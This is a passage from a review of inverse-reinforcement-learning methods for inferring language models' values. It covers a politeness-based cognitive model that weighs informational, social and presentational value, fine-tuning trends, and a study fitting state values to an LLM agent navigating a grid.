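Another approach measures how a language model weighs a few values that people recognise, instead of reconstructing the training reward. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a cognitive model that psychologists developed to explain why people are polite. For example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks the speaker how it tasted. The speaker chooses among four adjectives and their negations. A speaker who wants to be both honest and kind may say that the cake was "not amazing".

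The speaker is Boltzmann-rational, and the value of each description is a weighted sum of three parts:

- *Informational value* is higher when the listener is more likely to infer the true rating.
- *Social value* is higher when the rating the listener infers is more pleasant.
- *Presentational value* is higher when the listener is more likely to infer the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

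The calculation therefore includes a model of the listener, who reasons about the speaker. This is closer to the original work on inverse planning than a linear reward over text features is. Murthy and colleagues used each language model's choices to compute a posterior over the three weights, the projected balance, and the speaker's reliability.

No one knows the true weights for these models, so the method cannot be scored as it was in the toxicity experiments. But the researchers could check whether the inferred weights moved in the expected direction. When they instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, the inferred informational weight rose. When they instructed the models to be kind, the projected balance shifted sharply towards kindness. These shifts were larger than in people given the same goals. When the models were allowed a small amount of reasoning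 before answering, the projected balance moved 0.23 towards honesty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also tracked open models during fine-tuning. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback data. Data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher informational weight than data that emphasised harmlessness. This matches what the datasets were designed to teach, but it tests only the direction of the effect.

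On held-out choices, the fitted weights had half the squared error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 compared with 0.06). Beating random weights is a weak test, and it does not show that honesty, kindness and self-presentation are the right values to measure. Murthy and colleagues note that other goals may describe language models better. For example, a model that simply tended to choose short answers would still receive weights for all three values.

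### Agents that act over several steps

Most of these experiments treat a whole reply as one action, so they do not test whether a model plans. Some newer work applies IRL to sequences of steps, but its aim is to improve models. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each token from expert solutions and uses it to train reasoning models. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reduces records of an agent's work to a small set of states and actions, infers a reward from how the records rank, and uses it to find a better policy.

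At least one study uses IRL to examine what a multi-step language agent prefers. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Their method computes a value for every state from the language model's activations and assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent that compares the values of the possible next states.

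The fitted model predicted 45.2% of the agent's moves in states it had not seen. When the researchers made the agent act without reasoning first, a separately fitted model predicted only 29.2%. Guessing at random among the four moves would give 25%.

A separate experiment, in a grid with four rooms, kept the activations the same but changed the moves that the method had to explain. The method predicted 45.4% of the agent's own moves and 96.0% of the moves chosen by an optimal planner. The activations therefore contained enough information to rank moves correctly for the task, but the fitted values explained the agent's behaviour poorly. Some of the gap may come from ties, since the agent may choose any of several equally short routes, while the planner's training labels use only one. The rest could come from errors that do not follow the Boltzmann formula or from preferences that the linear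 value function cannot express.

This is also a limited form of inverse planning, because the method looks one move ahead and infers the value of each state, not the reward that produces it. A high value for the key's cell could mean that the agent is pursuing the key for its own sake or to reach the goal. An investigator could distinguish the two by removing the door and checking whether the agent still detours for the key.

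Another difficulty is that the agent's choice of move can depend on its reasoning as well as on the grid. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning partway and added a sentence stating that the second most likely move was correct. Even when the agent had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, the added sentence switched its preference to the suggested move in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of all cases. A rationality model based only on the grid would have to treat these switches as random errors, because the grid had not changed. Including the reasoning text in the state would solve that problem, but almost every state would then occur only once.
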